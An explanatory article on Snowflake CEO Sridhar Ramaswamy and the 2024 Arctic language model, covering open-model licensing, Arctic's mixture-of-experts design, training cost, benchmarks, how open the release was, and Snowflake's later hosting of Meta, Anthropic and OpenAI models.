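# Sridhar Ramaswamy, Snowflake Arctic and open AI models

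## Ramaswamy, Snowflake and the meaning of "open" before Arctic

Since February 2024, Sridhar Ramaswamy has been chief executive of Snowflake, a company that stores business data in the cloud and sells the computing power to analyze it. That April, Snowflake released Arctic, a large language model that anyone may download, change and sell. Such a model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write, summarize and answer questions. Snowflake presented Arctic as an open model. Meta and Databricks were using similar words for models with much tighter conditions. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, had already accused Meta of misusing the term.

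### Ramaswamy's career

Ramaswamy started out as a database researcher, with a doctorate from Brown University and a few years at Bell Labs. He joined Google in early 2003 and landed on the team that served ads beside search results. He described this as an accident in *An Interview with Snowflake CEO Sridhar Ramaswamy About Data and AI*, published in 2025 by Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business. He eventually ran all of Google's advertising products. During his 15 years there, the advertising business grew from $1.5 billion to more than $100 billion, according to Snowflake's (2024) announcement of his appointment as chief executive.

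In 2019 he co-founded Neeva, an ad-free subscription search engine. By early 2023 Neeva could answer questions in prose with citations. Its software retrieved relevant web pages and then had a language model summarize them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Neeva had an index of six to eight billion pages and little money, so its engineers tuned small models, of seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), to write the summaries. Ramaswamy had therefore put cheap models to practical use before he ran a data company. He told Stratechery that Neeva had picked the right problem two or three years too early, and that his team was tired.

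Snowflake bought Neeva in May 2023 for its expertise in search and AI, and Neeva closed its consumer search engine before the sale went through. Ramaswamy joined as senior vice president of AI. He had agreed with Frank Slootman, then Snowflake's chief executive, to stay for six months and draw up a plan for AI. Instead, on February 28, 2024, he replaced Slootman, who stayed on as chairman. Slootman told investors that the arrival of generative AI called for "a hard-driving technologist", the trade publication CIO Dive reported. The share price fell about 20% overnight. Ramaswamy later attributed the fall to the combination of Slootman's departure and a forecast of 22% growth, when analysts had expected 30%.

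### What Snowflake sells

Snowflake's original product is a data warehouse, a database for analyzing large amounts of business information. In older systems, a company bought a machine with fixed storage and processing power, and analysts with heavy jobs had to take turns. Snowflake's founders separated storage from computing so that many teams could work on the same data at once, each with as much processing power as its job needed. Companies also use Snowflake to share live data with each other. S&P Global and the New York Stock Exchange distribute data products through it.

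Snowflake charges by use. Large customers commit to spending a set amount in return for a lower price, but Snowflake counts the money as revenue only when they use the computing they have bought. Revenue rose 36% to $2.8 billion in the year to January 31, 2024, according to Snowflake's *2024 Annual Report and Proxy Statement* (2024). In the last quarter of that year, product revenue was $738.1 million of the $774.7 million total, or about 95% (Snowflake, 2024).

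This way of charging gives Snowflake a reason to want cheap models. Suppose an insurer wants to sort a million claim letters and match them to its policy records. It needs a language model to read the letters, but it also needs storage, search and a lot of ordinary database work, which Snowflake sells. If the model costs too much, the insurer drops the project and Snowflake earns nothing from it. Snowflake also benefits when models are interchangeable, because a supplier with the only good model could charge so much that little was left for anyone else.

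Ramaswamy has made nearly the same argument about storage. Under him Snowflake embraced open data formats, which let customers keep their data elsewhere and still analyze it with Snowflake. Snowflake lost some storage revenue, but Ramaswamy told Stratechery that many large customers hold hundreds of times as much data in general cloud storage as they do in Snowflake, and Snowflake could now sell computing on that data too. He also said that a world with only one, two or three big model providers would not be a good outcome, and that progress in models had helped to prevent an oligopoly. He may well believe this on principle, but competition among model providers is also in Snowflake's interest.

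But Snowflake also charges for the use of models, so a lower price means less revenue from each request, and Snowflake gains only if customers run enough additional work. Ramaswamy also does not think that Snowflake benefits from waste. He tells his sales staff that any inefficient computation is "a ticking time bomb", because the customer will find out about it and be angry.

Snowflake sells access to models through Cortex AI, which it launched in November 2023 as Snowflake Cortex. An analyst can write a query in SQL, the standard database language, using a function that summarizes a text, translates it or rates its sentiment. Snowflake runs the model on processors it manages, so customers don't have to buy or run AI hardware, and returns the result with the rest of the data. Programmers can also choose a larger general-purpose model and build a chatbot that answers from company documents.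 Snowflake promises that customers' data stays within its security controls.

### Degrees of openness

A company that makes a model can keep it on its own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send text and receive text back. OpenAI sold GPT-4 this way. The customer never holds a copy, and the company can change the model, withdraw it or raise the price.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on their own machines. The license determines how they may use it. Some developers write their own licenses with restrictions, as Meta did for its Llama models and Databricks did for its DBRX model. Others use Apache 2.0, a standard software license with few conditions. A full release also includes the training data and the code, so outsiders can examine how the model was made and try to reproduce it.

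Apache 2.0 long predates large language models. *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (Apache Software Foundation, 2004) gives users a perpetual, irrevocable copyright license to copy, modify and distribute the work, plus a license to any patents it relies on. Anyone who passes the work on must include the license, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. They may sell the result and put their own terms on their modifications. The license does not restrict what the work is used for or how large the user can be.

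Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, from July 2023, has both. A company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. An acceptable use policy ruled out military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure, among many other uses. The license also barred anyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve a different large language model. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that Meta seemed to want "a little bit of control" over who used the model and for what. He did not consider it fully open source.

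Databricks (2024) reused much of this in its license for DBRX, in places word for word. The license has the same threshold of 700 million users and the same ban on improving other models. Databricks added a requirement that users make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. It also reserved the right to restrict improper use "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how it could restrict a copy on somebody else's computer.

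| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 2 | DBRX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can any company use it commercially? | Yes | Not above 700 million monthly users without Meta's permission | Not above 700 million monthly users without Databricks' permission |
| Are some purposes off limits? | No | Yes, under an acceptable use policy | Yes, under an acceptable use policy |
| Can users improve other language models with it? | Yes | Only Llama 2 and its derivatives | Only DBRX and its derivatives |
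| Must users keep up with new versions? | No | No | They must make reasonable efforts |
| What if a user sues, claiming that the model infringes their rights? | They lose the patent license, and only if the suit is about patents | They lose the whole license | They lose the whole license |

The user threshold affects only a few very large companies, though it gets the most attention. Synthedia's *Databricks Claims a Performance Lead with a New Open LLM* called it the TikTok exclusion. For an ordinary business, the ban on using Llama 2's output to improve other models matters more. A bank would have broken the terms if it had Llama 2 write thousands of sample answers and then used them to train a smaller model from another maker.

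*Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of two later agreements, shows that Meta kept the ban in the license for Llama 3, released on April 18, 2024, but removed it for Llama 3.1 that July. Both licenses kept the threshold and required anyone who distributed a model built on Llama to display a "Built with" label and start the new model's name with "Llama".

Meta called Llama 2 open source. The Open Source Initiative replied in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that an open source license may not discriminate against particular users or fields of work, and that Meta's did both. It objected only to the label and accepted Meta's wish to hold back competitors. The objection applies equally to the DBRX license, because Databricks copied the disputed clauses.

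Apache 2.0 passes that test easily. But a license covers only what the maker chooses to release, and Apache 2.0 applies to a work in "Source or Object form", meaning either the form a programmer would edit or the finished product. A company can therefore release only a model's weights under Apache 2.0 and keep the data and training code to itself. Whether such a model counted as open source was unsettled in early 2024.

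The Open Source Initiative gave its answer on October 28, 2024, the day SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on it and six months after Arctic came out. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms real, the maker has to provide three things:

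- the parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The same requirements apply to anyone who claims to offer only "open source weights".

The third item does not require makers to release all of their training data. In its answers to common questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative explained that makers must share whatever data they legally can, state where to get public or purchasable data, and describe in detail anything they cannot share, such as medical records. Some critics wanted makers to release all of the data in every case. The organization answered that this would limit open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on data that anyone may republish.

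Volunteers had tried the definition out on existing models. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, were among the five that passed. Llama 2 failed, and so did Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, although both companies had released weights under Apache 2.0. A few months before, Synthedia had praised Grok-1 for its "true open-source" license, which was an accurate description of the license. The Open Source Initiative said that the results were a learning exercise and certified nothing. Even so, they show that a model can have a fully open source license without meeting the definition of an open source model.

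### Partners' models and a rival's release

In early 2024 Snowflake relied mainly on other companies for its general-purpose models. Llama 2 was the first one it announced for Cortex. On March 5, six days after Ramaswamy became chief executive, Snowflake (2024) announced a multiyear partnership with Mistral. Snowflake's investment arm, Snowflake Ventures, also invested in Mistral's Series A round. The companies did not disclose the amount invested or the exact length of the partnership.

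Snowflake's customers got a preview of three Mistral models. Mixtral 8x7B and the smaller Mistral 7B were open-weight models under Apache 2.0. The main attraction was Mistral Large, whose weights Mistral kept private. VentureBeat ranked it just behind GPT-4 at the time and described all three as an "open" family of models, although Mistral Large was proprietary.

In his statement, Ramaswamy said that Snowflake was giving customers "one of the most powerful LLMs on the market" and went on to talk about cost, security and privacy, but he did not mention openness. The company raised that theme further down in the same announcement, where it noted that it had recently joined the AI Alliance, a group that promotes "open, safe, and responsible AI". On this evidence, Ramaswamy spent his first week selling a choice of strong models close to the customer's data, and whether anyone could download them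 made little difference to the pitch.

Snowflake's rival Databricks released DBRX, a model it had built itself, on March 27, 2024. Databricks' *Introducing DBRX* describes a mixture of experts, a design in which each token (a piece of text, often part of a word) passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer in DBRX has 16 experts and uses four at a time, which allows 1,820 combinations. Mixtral and Grok-1 choose two from eight, which allows 28. Only 36 billion of DBRX's 132 billion parameters are active for any one token, which lowers the cost of running it.

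Databricks trained DBRX on 12 trillion tokens of text and code, using 3,072 Nvidia H100 chips. The main work took three months. *DBRX*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, estimated the cost at $10 million to $30 million, and at least double that for a company starting from nothing.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, DBRX scored 73.7%, against 71.4% for Mixtral and 70.0% for GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model that Databricks most wanted to beat. GPT-4 was well ahead at 86.4%. Databricks chose the comparisons and did much of the testing itself, but it also published the unfavorable results.

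Databricks published DBRX's weights but not its training data. In the headline of its press release, Databricks (2024) still called DBRX a new standard for "open source models", though the company's own researchers wrote more carefully of an "open" model under an "open license". Databricks had its own commercial motive, and DBRX was in part a demonstration. The company sold customers the tools to train models on their own data, and said it built models like DBRX to work out a process those customers could follow.

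Snowflake had no comparable model of its own. It offered Llama 2 under Meta's conditions and Mistral's models under a contract, and it owned a small stake in Mistral. It released Arctic four weeks after DBRX came out.

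## April 2024: how Arctic was built and how open it was

Snowflake released Arctic on April 24, 2024, eight weeks after Ramaswamy became chief executive. Snowflake (2024) called it "The Most Open, Enterprise-Grade Large Language Model" in the headline of its press release. In a prepared statement, Ramaswamy called the launch "a watershed moment for Snowflake" and said the company was "furthering the frontiers of what open source AI can do" by offering the model "in a truly open way".

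He was less enthusiastic about models when he briefed reporters that week. ITPro's *Snowflake unveils Arctic, an enterprise-grade LLM* quotes him as saying that creating a model, or using someone else's, was "not going to be a value differentiator", because customers want finished products. He also said that AI was "rapidly decentralizing" and that this was good for everyone. Snowflake could easily have waited for another company's open model, but he thought building one would help customers get more value from their data. VentureBeat's *Snowflake launches Arctic, an open mixture-of-experts LLM* quotes him on the eventual goal, a service that lets business users "directly talk to data". CIO Dive reported that he told the same briefing that "Snowflake is a data company" and that it still spent most of its resources on data.

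### Architecture

Arctic is a transformer, the standard design for language models, in which text passes through a stack of layers. Arctic has 35. What is unusual is that each layer has two paths side by side:

1. Every token goes through the dense path, so called because it uses all of its parameters every time. The dense paths of all the layers add up to a complete model of 10 billion parameters.
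2. On the other path, a small router scores 128 experts and sends the token to the two with the highest scores.
3. The layer adds the experts' output to the dense output and passes the sum to the next layer.

Snowflake gives the size of each expert as 3.66 billion parameters, and the published totals follow from that:

- Total: 10 + 128 × 3.66 = 478.5, or about 480 billion parameters.
- Active for any one token: 10 + 2 × 3.66 = 17.3, or about 17 billion.

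Each expert's 3.66 billion parameters are spread over the 35 layers, about 105 million in each, and the router chooses again at every layer, so the word "expert" is a little misleading. The experts learn together in a single training run, although the journalist Anirban Ghoshal, in a news report on the launch, described Arctic as a combination of 128 smaller models and said that designs of this kind join models trained on different data. Snowflake also penalized the router for overusing some experts, and Snowflake (2024) later reported that tokens were spread almost evenly across the experts during fine-tuning.

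Arctic's 128 experts can form 8,128 pairs, more than four times as many combinations as in DBRX. Several of Arctic's researchers had come from the Microsoft team behind DeepSpeed, a widely used software library for training large models. They had concluded that a model's quality depended mainly on how many experts it had, how many total parameters it had and how many ways the experts could be combined. All of these can grow without adding to the computation per token.

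The drawback is the time chips spend exchanging data. The experts are spread across many chips, so at every layer each chip has to send its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts, then wait for the results. With 128 experts, this exchange can take up much of the training time. Arctic's dense path helps because it doesn't need the results from the experts in the same layer, so the chips can work on it while the tokens are in transit. For example, if the exchange takes six milliseconds and the dense computation eight, overlapping them cuts the total from 14 milliseconds to eight. Snowflake said that the overlap hid "a big portion" of the delay, but didn't give a figure.

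Other developers have since addressed the same bottleneck through their training software. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) describes a system that lets chips exchange data while they compute and compresses the data they exchange. It trained a 352-billion-parameter model on 1,440 Nvidia chips 1.88 times as efficiently as Megatron-LM, a standard training package.

### Training data

Snowflake trained Arctic on 3.5 trillion tokens, in stages of 1 trillion, 1.5 trillion and 1 trillion. After hundreds of small trial runs, the researchers had decided that a model could learn common sense and general language early, while coding, math and SQL were better learned later.

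Snowflake's *The Recipe for Success*, published in August 2024, describes Arctic's training data. In the first stage, 40.5% of the text came from RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, and another 20% came from other copies of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Only 4.5% was code. In the second and third stages, Snowflake raised the share of code and scientific material to 25% and repeated SQL examples more often than other text. It also used public collections of patents, court opinions and company filings.

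The researchers tried to set the proportions of this mixture automatically, using a published method that trains a small model and adjusts the mix as it learns. The method reduced the share of scientific papers and did not improve test scores. They suspected that the papers were too hard for such a small model, and compared the method to letting schoolchildren choose their own textbooks. They based the final proportions on those Meta had published for its first LLaMA model, many experiments and, by their own account, intuition.

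### The $2 million claim

Snowflake said that Arctic's training compute cost "roughly under $2 million" and that Llama 3 70B, the larger of the two models Meta had released six days earlier, had used 17 times as much compute. Readers can check the compute comparison using a common rule of thumb, that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Two of these are for running the token through the model, and four are for working out how to adjust the parameters.

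For Arctic, that gives 6 × 17 billion × 3.5 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10²³ operations. The table shows the same calculation for other models, using the parameter and token counts in *Snowflake Arctic 101*, a guide from the software vendor Flexera.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Multiple of Arctic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic | 17 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1 |
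| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 2.4 |
| DBRX | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 17.6 |

The results closely match Snowflake's figures. Snowflake claimed that Llama 3 70B took 17 times as much compute as Arctic, that DBRX took seven times as much, and that Arctic took less than half the compute of the other two. Snowflake therefore probably used the same rule, which compares amounts of arithmetic rather than costs. This makes Arctic look somewhat better than a cost comparison would, because a model with many experts usually uses each chip less efficiently than a dense model does.

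The dollar figure is also credible. Snowflake used about 1,000 chips for three weeks, according to BigDATAwire's *Snowflake Touts Speed, Efficiency of New ‘Arctic’ LLM* (2024). That is 504,000 chip-hours at about $4 each, a believable price for a large customer at the time. To finish in three weeks, Snowflake needed each chip to do about 200 trillion operations a second. A well-run project could reach that speed, which is roughly a fifth of the maximum for the Nvidia H100s that Snowflake rented from Amazon.

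Three weeks on 1,000 chips accounts for the whole $2 million, so the sum covers little beyond the final training run. Snowflake said the project took just under three months. @Scale's *Training Arctic at Snowflake*, a summary of a talk by Snowflake engineers, describes the rest of the work, which was collecting, annotating, filtering and deduplicating the data and running experiments on different mixtures. Some of those experiments used models of 350 million parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, a hundred runs of that size would add about 18% to the compute. The researchers also trained larger trial models, with 2 billion and 7 billion active parameters, to prepare for fine-tuning. The $2 million also excludes salaries. Snowflake never published a total, so nobody outside the company can say what a customer would have to spend to do the same from scratch.

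### Benchmark scores

Snowflake judged Arctic mainly by a measure of its own, which it called "enterprise intelligence". This is the average of three scores:

- **Coding** averages two tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in which the model writes short Python programs that have to run correctly.
- **SQL** is a test called Spider. The model turns a question such as "How many branches have more than an average number of memberships?" into a database query, and Snowflake checks whether the query returns the right rows.
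- **Instruction following** is a test called IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

Snowflake ran the tests on all the models itself. The table shows the resulting scores as percentages, with an average calculated from the three parts.

| Test | Arctic | DBRX | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 64.3 | 61.0 | 59.2 | 71.9 | 69.9 |
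| SQL | 79.0 | 76.3 | 69.9 | 80.2 | 79.2 |
| Instruction following | 52.4 | 27.6 | 42.7 | 43.6 | 61.5 |
| **"Enterprise intelligence"** | **65.2** | **55.0** | **57.3** | **65.2** | **70.2** |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.3 | 73.7 | 65.7 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| School math (GSM8K) | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 91.4 | 84.2 |

Arctic's overall score matched Llama 3 70B's to the first decimal place, which was impressive with a seventeenth of the compute. But it tied only because it was better at following instructions. Llama 3 70B was better at coding and slightly better at SQL, which are presumably the skills a data company's customers care about most. Instruction following also accounts for about four-fifths of Arctic's lead over DBRX.

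Snowflake claimed more for Arctic than its own results supported. Its launch post called Arctic "the best open source model for off-the-shelf enterprise use cases", although Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral's newer and larger model, beat it on all three parts of the average. The press release credited Arctic with "leading performance" on MMLU, but Arctic scored below every other model in the table except Llama 3 8B, and also below the older Llama 2 70B, which scored 68.6%.

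The researchers were more candid about MMLU than the press release was. They acknowledged the lower score and called it a natural result of a small training budget, since MMLU scores rise steadily with compute. They expected a larger model, already in training, to do better. In a longer defense that July, Snowflake (2024) asked how much astronomy an accountant needs to know. It said Arctic scored close to 75% on MMLU's medical questions, above the pass mark of about 60%. Beyond that point, it argued, training for a business-focused model should prioritize other skills.

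This is a reasonable defense of the compute budget, since Arctic beat Llama 3 8B with half the compute even on MMLU, the test it did worst on. The argument about accountants is weaker. An assistant that answers questions about a company's data often needs background knowledge to understand what the user means, and the 17-point gap behind Llama 3 70B in math is harder to dismiss as trivia.

In *Phi 3 and Arctic*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, called the measure "nebulous, and bordering on cringe" and said that Arctic had failed his own basic tasks when he tried the demo. He had thought that Arctic might break the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores, but concluded that the relationship held up better than he had assumed. Mike Finley of the analytics company Answer Rocket told Ghoshal that businesses should try Arctic on their own work instead of relying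 on academic tests. According to SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake is taking on OpenAI, Google, Meta and others* (2024), Doug Henschen, an analyst at Constellation Research, also wanted independent tests and said that Snowflake was "clearly responding to the competitive threat" from DBRX.

Galileo, a company that sells AI testing tools, published one of the few outside results for Arctic in its *Model Insights*. The company asked Arctic questions about documents, and the model scored 0.85 for keeping its answers to what the documents contained. This task is close to what Snowflake's customers wanted a model for, but the test used only short documents.

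### Context and memory

Arctic could handle only short texts. The question, any supporting documents and the answer all had to fit in a context window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words. A chatbot could look at a few passages from a contract but not the whole contract. Snowflake said that within weeks it would add a way to generate text of unlimited length, and that it hoped to work with outside developers on a window of 32,000 tokens. *Arctic Instruct*, a listing by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, still gives the window as 4,000 tokens.

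The other limit was memory. Arctic uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, but the next token may need different experts, so all 480 billion have to be kept in memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, that takes 960 gigabytes, and a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has only 640. Snowflake could fit Arctic on one such server only by rounding each parameter to a single byte, which cut the total to 480 gigabytes. Arctic then produced more than 70 tokens a second for a single user. Serving many users at once took two servers, because each conversation needs its own memory.

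Llama 3 70B, rounded in the same way, needs about 70 gigabytes. Dylan Patel, chief analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Ghoshal that Arctic was better than Llama 3 on computation "but not on memory", and that it suited jobs run in bulk more than live conversation. Lambert said it was an enterprise model because only enterprises had the hardware to use it. Arctic was so large that Snowflake once needed 30 minutes to load it onto its chips, according to the company's *Model Hotswapping*. Engineers cut the time to two minutes by dividing up the parameters in advance.

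Snowflake said in its launch post that customers could fine-tune Arctic on a single node, meaning a whole server. BigDATAwire correctly reported that this was a server with eight GPUs, but VentureBeat and CIO Dive reported that a single GPU was enough.

### How open "truly open" was

Snowflake's research team used "truly open" to mean that it would give free access to the weights and code under Apache 2.0 and was "open sourcing all of our data recipes and research insights".

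Snowflake kept its promise to release the weights. Snowflake's *Arctic* (2024), its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists both the instruct model, which Snowflake tuned to follow instructions, and the base model it started from. The base model is useful to anyone who wants to tune it differently. The European Open Source AI Index's *Snowflake Arctic* (2026), an item-by-item review of the release, marks the base weights as restricted, but that looks like a mistake, since Snowflake lists them next to the instruct model.

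The code was less complete. Snowflake published instructions for running Arctic and announced a method for fine-tuning it cheaply. Baris Gultekin, its head of AI, told reporters that the company was "making the code available for fine-tuning", but one copy of the project's GitHub page listed fine-tuning tutorials as coming soon. The European Open Source AI Index found only "sparse training code", though it considered that code well documented. Outsiders could run Arctic but not repeat its training with what Snowflake had published.

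Snowflake was more open about its data than most companies. It named the main datasets, many of which are public, and gave their proportions. It did not release the training data itself, the 3.5 trillion tokens left after it filtered the data and removed duplicates. It said the fine-tuning data contained about 1.4 million examples and described the types of material, but did not name the datasets. Hyoun Park of Amalgam Insights told Ghoshal that an open license let Snowflake keep what was truly proprietary, the training process and the data. He was right about much of the process, but Snowflake later revealed more about the data than his comment suggests.

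Snowflake planned to publish the "research insights" in a cookbook, a series of articles on more than 20 subjects that would appear daily over the following month. The day after the launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) found two articles, on the architecture and the training system, and praised their depth in *Snowflake Arctic Cookbook*. Snowflake then published one on data sources, one on instruction tuning in May and one on evaluation in July. The August article on data proportions brings the total to six. There may have been a few more, but the daily schedule slipped. On one version of its research page, Snowflake still marked three topics as "Coming Soon", including advanced architecture, which the launch post had singled out. Snowflake did not publish a full technical paper either.

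Arctic would probably not meet the Open Source Initiative's later definition because of the missing training code. It was still considerably more open than DBRX or Llama, a view shared by Andy Thurai of Constellation Research, and Lambert placed it on "a small list of very open models". In Snowflake's press release, Andrew Ng, the chief executive of Landing AI, called the release "an exciting step", and Dani Yogatama of the model maker Reka welcomed a "truly-open" model. Their praise deserves less weight because Snowflake Ventures had recently invested in both companies.

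### Safety testing

Snowflake published much less about safety. Its model card, the standard summary released with a model, gives five scores, for general knowledge, math, SQL, instruction following and coding. Neither that card nor the separate one in NVIDIA's *snowflake / arctic* includes anything on safety testing.

In the cookbook's May article on instruction tuning, the researchers wrote that they had not done "any alignment training whatsoever". In this usual stage, developers train a model on people's preferences between answers, partly to make it refuse harmful requests. The researchers invited outside developers to do this training themselves.

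In July Snowflake named three safety tests it had used, in addition to unspecified manual checks. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. HHH, short for helpful, honest and harmless, pairs a risky question with a better and a worse answer. RealToxicityPrompts measures how offensive a model's text becomes when it continues a given passage. Snowflake explained how the tests are scored but did not give Arctic's results, and in May its researchers had said only that the model performed "competitively" on HHH. The first two tests measure which ready-made answer a model assigns a higher probability, so they do not show what Arctic would write if someone asked it for help with a crime. Snowflake published no test of that kind, so a business that downloaded Arctic to build a public chatbot would have had to do that testing itself.

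## From Snowflake's own model to other companies' models, 2024 to 2025

When Snowflake's researchers released Arctic, they said they were already training a larger model. Over the next ten months, the company added models from several other companies to Cortex AI. Meta's Llama 3.1 came in July 2024, Anthropic signed a deal in November, and DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's models followed in early 2025. Snowflake did not mention a larger Arctic when it announced the Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI deals. By April 2025, Ramaswamy was saying that Snowflake was "not a foundation model company", meaning it was not in the business of making large general-purpose models.

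### Hosting Meta's Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024, three months after Arctic came out. Snowflake (2024) announced the same day that it would host the whole family. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, so each token takes nearly 24 times as much computation as in Arctic. It could also process 128,000 tokens at once, compared with Arctic's 4,096. Snowflake had designed Arctic to be cheap to run, and its researchers were now trying to reduce the high cost of running the largest Llama model.

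They solved the problem partly with the one-byte rounding they had used for Arctic, which cut the model to 405 gigabytes, small enough for one server. For the longest texts, they divided the work among several servers. Snowflake reported that its system answered in as little as a third of the time existing open source software took, and handled 1.4 times as much work overall. Snowflake did not name that software.

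Snowflake worked with Hugging Face and the open source projects DeepSpeed and vLLM to develop code for running and fine-tuning the model, then published it. Anyone with a copy of Llama could use the code, including Snowflake's competitors. Snowflake also offered to help customers distill the model, which means using its answers to train a smaller and cheaper one. Meta had just made this easier by dropping its ban on using Llama's output to improve other models.

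The announcement also covered Cortex Guard, a filter that blocks harmful text from any model in Cortex AI. Snowflake had released Arctic without training it to refuse harmful requests, but now sold customers a separate safeguard. Cortex Guard relied on Llama Guard 2, another open-weight model from Meta.

Vivek Raghunathan, Snowflake's head of AI engineering, spoke for the company in the announcement. The following spring, Ramaswamy told Stratechery that Snowflake had "an excellent partnership with Meta and the Llama team".

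### Ramaswamy's hope for cheaper models

In June 2024, between the releases of Arctic and Llama 3.1, Ramaswamy still wanted Snowflake to take part in model research. In Runtime's interview from Snowflake's annual conference, *Snowflake CEO Sridhar Ramaswamy* (2024), he said that a data company needed language models as "a core competency". He compared them to Hadoop, software for processing data across many machines, which cloud companies had once needed to master. Snowflake therefore had one team for foundation models, another for running them and a third for applications.

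But he did not want to join a "rat race that can cost billions of dollars". He hoped that a credible model would never cost a billion dollars, because if it did, only three to five companies in the world could make one. He wanted broader research, "with companies like Snowflake participating".

He returned to the subject that summer in *Snowflake CEO Sridhar Ramaswamy on Using Data to Create Simple, Reliable AI*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, which had funded Neeva. He called competition "overall healthy" and said that a world with only three next-generation models would be "a bad ending". He also said that making models from scratch looked "very, very hard" for anyone without a large cloud provider or another strong business behind them. One reason was that companies like Meta "basically have infinite budgets" and were willing to give their models away.

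This complicated his hope, because Meta's free models gave Snowflake an alternative to OpenAI but also made it harder for smaller companies to make money from models. Competition would also suffer if Meta stopped releasing them. When Sequoia asked whom he most admired in AI, he chose people who built foundation models "on the cheap" and mentioned "Arthur" and "Danny". He presumably meant Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Dani Yogatama of Reka. Snowflake had invested in both companies.

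Ramaswamy was relaxed about who made the models because he thought most of the difficulty lay outside them. He said that GPT-4 on its own answered only about 45% of questions about a company's data correctly, while Snowflake's Cortex Analyst, a product that turns plain questions into database queries, was "well in the 90s". These were his own figures, and he didn't describe the test. But his explanation is plausible. A large customer might have 200,000 tables, tens of thousands of them containing the word "revenue", and the word would not mean the same thing in all of them, so even a better model couldn't determine which definition the finance department uses.

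Snowflake's engineers limited Cortex Analyst to data that the customer had described in advance. They also made deciding whether to answer a question a separate step from answering it, so that different models could do each. Ramaswamy later told Stratechery that analysts could supply examples of questions the product should answer and questions it should refuse. He said that someone will always ask what revenue will be in 15 years, and that no model should answer that.

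### Anthropic and OpenAI

On November 20, 2024, Snowflake (2024) announced a multiyear partnership with Anthropic. Customers would be able to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a proprietary model, through Cortex AI in some of Amazon's US data centers. Snowflake also promised to use Claude as one of the main models in its products, including Cortex Analyst, and to have its employees use it. Snowflake did not give a price.

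CRN's *Snowflake Strikes Strategic Deal To Bring Anthropic’s AI Models* quotes Ramaswamy telling investors on that day's earnings call that the deal let companies build applications "using the model of their choice". That was true for programmers who picked a model from the Cortex list, but less so for customers who bought Snowflake's finished products, which Snowflake said would come "optimized for Claude out-of-the-box". Those customers could in principle use another model, but most people keep the default.

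On February 26, 2025, Snowflake (2025) announced that it would offer OpenAI's models in Cortex AI through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, at first in some US data centers. The models included GPT-4o, according to TechTarget's *Snowflake adds OpenAI models with Microsoft integration*. The two companies also planned to let people ask questions about their Snowflake data in Microsoft Teams and the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant by June.

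Ramaswamy told investors the same day that Snowflake was "the only data platform to seamlessly host both Anthropic and OpenAI's" models, according to MarketBeat's *Snowflake Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. He also mentioned that Snowflake offered Llama and DeepSeek, but his claim was about Anthropic's and OpenAI's proprietary models. More than 4,000 customers were using Snowflake's AI and machine learning products every week. When an analyst asked when these products would bring in more money, he said he expected "real revenue over the coming quarters". Snowflake was adding models before they brought in much revenue, and it could not be sure which ones customers would pay for.

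Snowflake expanded both relationships with $200 million deals, signing with Anthropic in December 2025 and with OpenAI two months later. SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake bypasses Microsoft to strike $200M multiyear deal with OpenAI* (2026) reported that Snowflake made the OpenAI deal directly, no longer going through Microsoft.

### What the "security perimeter" promises

Snowflake's main argument for using these models through Cortex AI instead of buying them directly was security. In *Beyond the Hype*, a spring 2025 interview on Snowflake's own Data Cloud Podcast, Ramaswamy said that having Anthropic's and OpenAI's models inside Snowflake's "security perimeter" was "a game changer".

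Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that answers questions about patient records. If it copies the records into a separate AI tool, it has to recreate its access rules there, and another company then holds the data. A chatbot built in Snowflake follows the existing rules, so a billing clerk who can't see diagnoses in the database can't get them from the chatbot either. Snowflake also promises that nobody will share what customers type or train new models on it.

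Snowflake can run an open-weight model itself, so the model's developer never receives customers' data. It can't do this with GPT-4o, because OpenAI doesn't release the weights. Snowflake said that OpenAI's models ran "within the security boundary", but it reached them through Microsoft's service, so customers also had to trust Microsoft to keep its side of the agreement.

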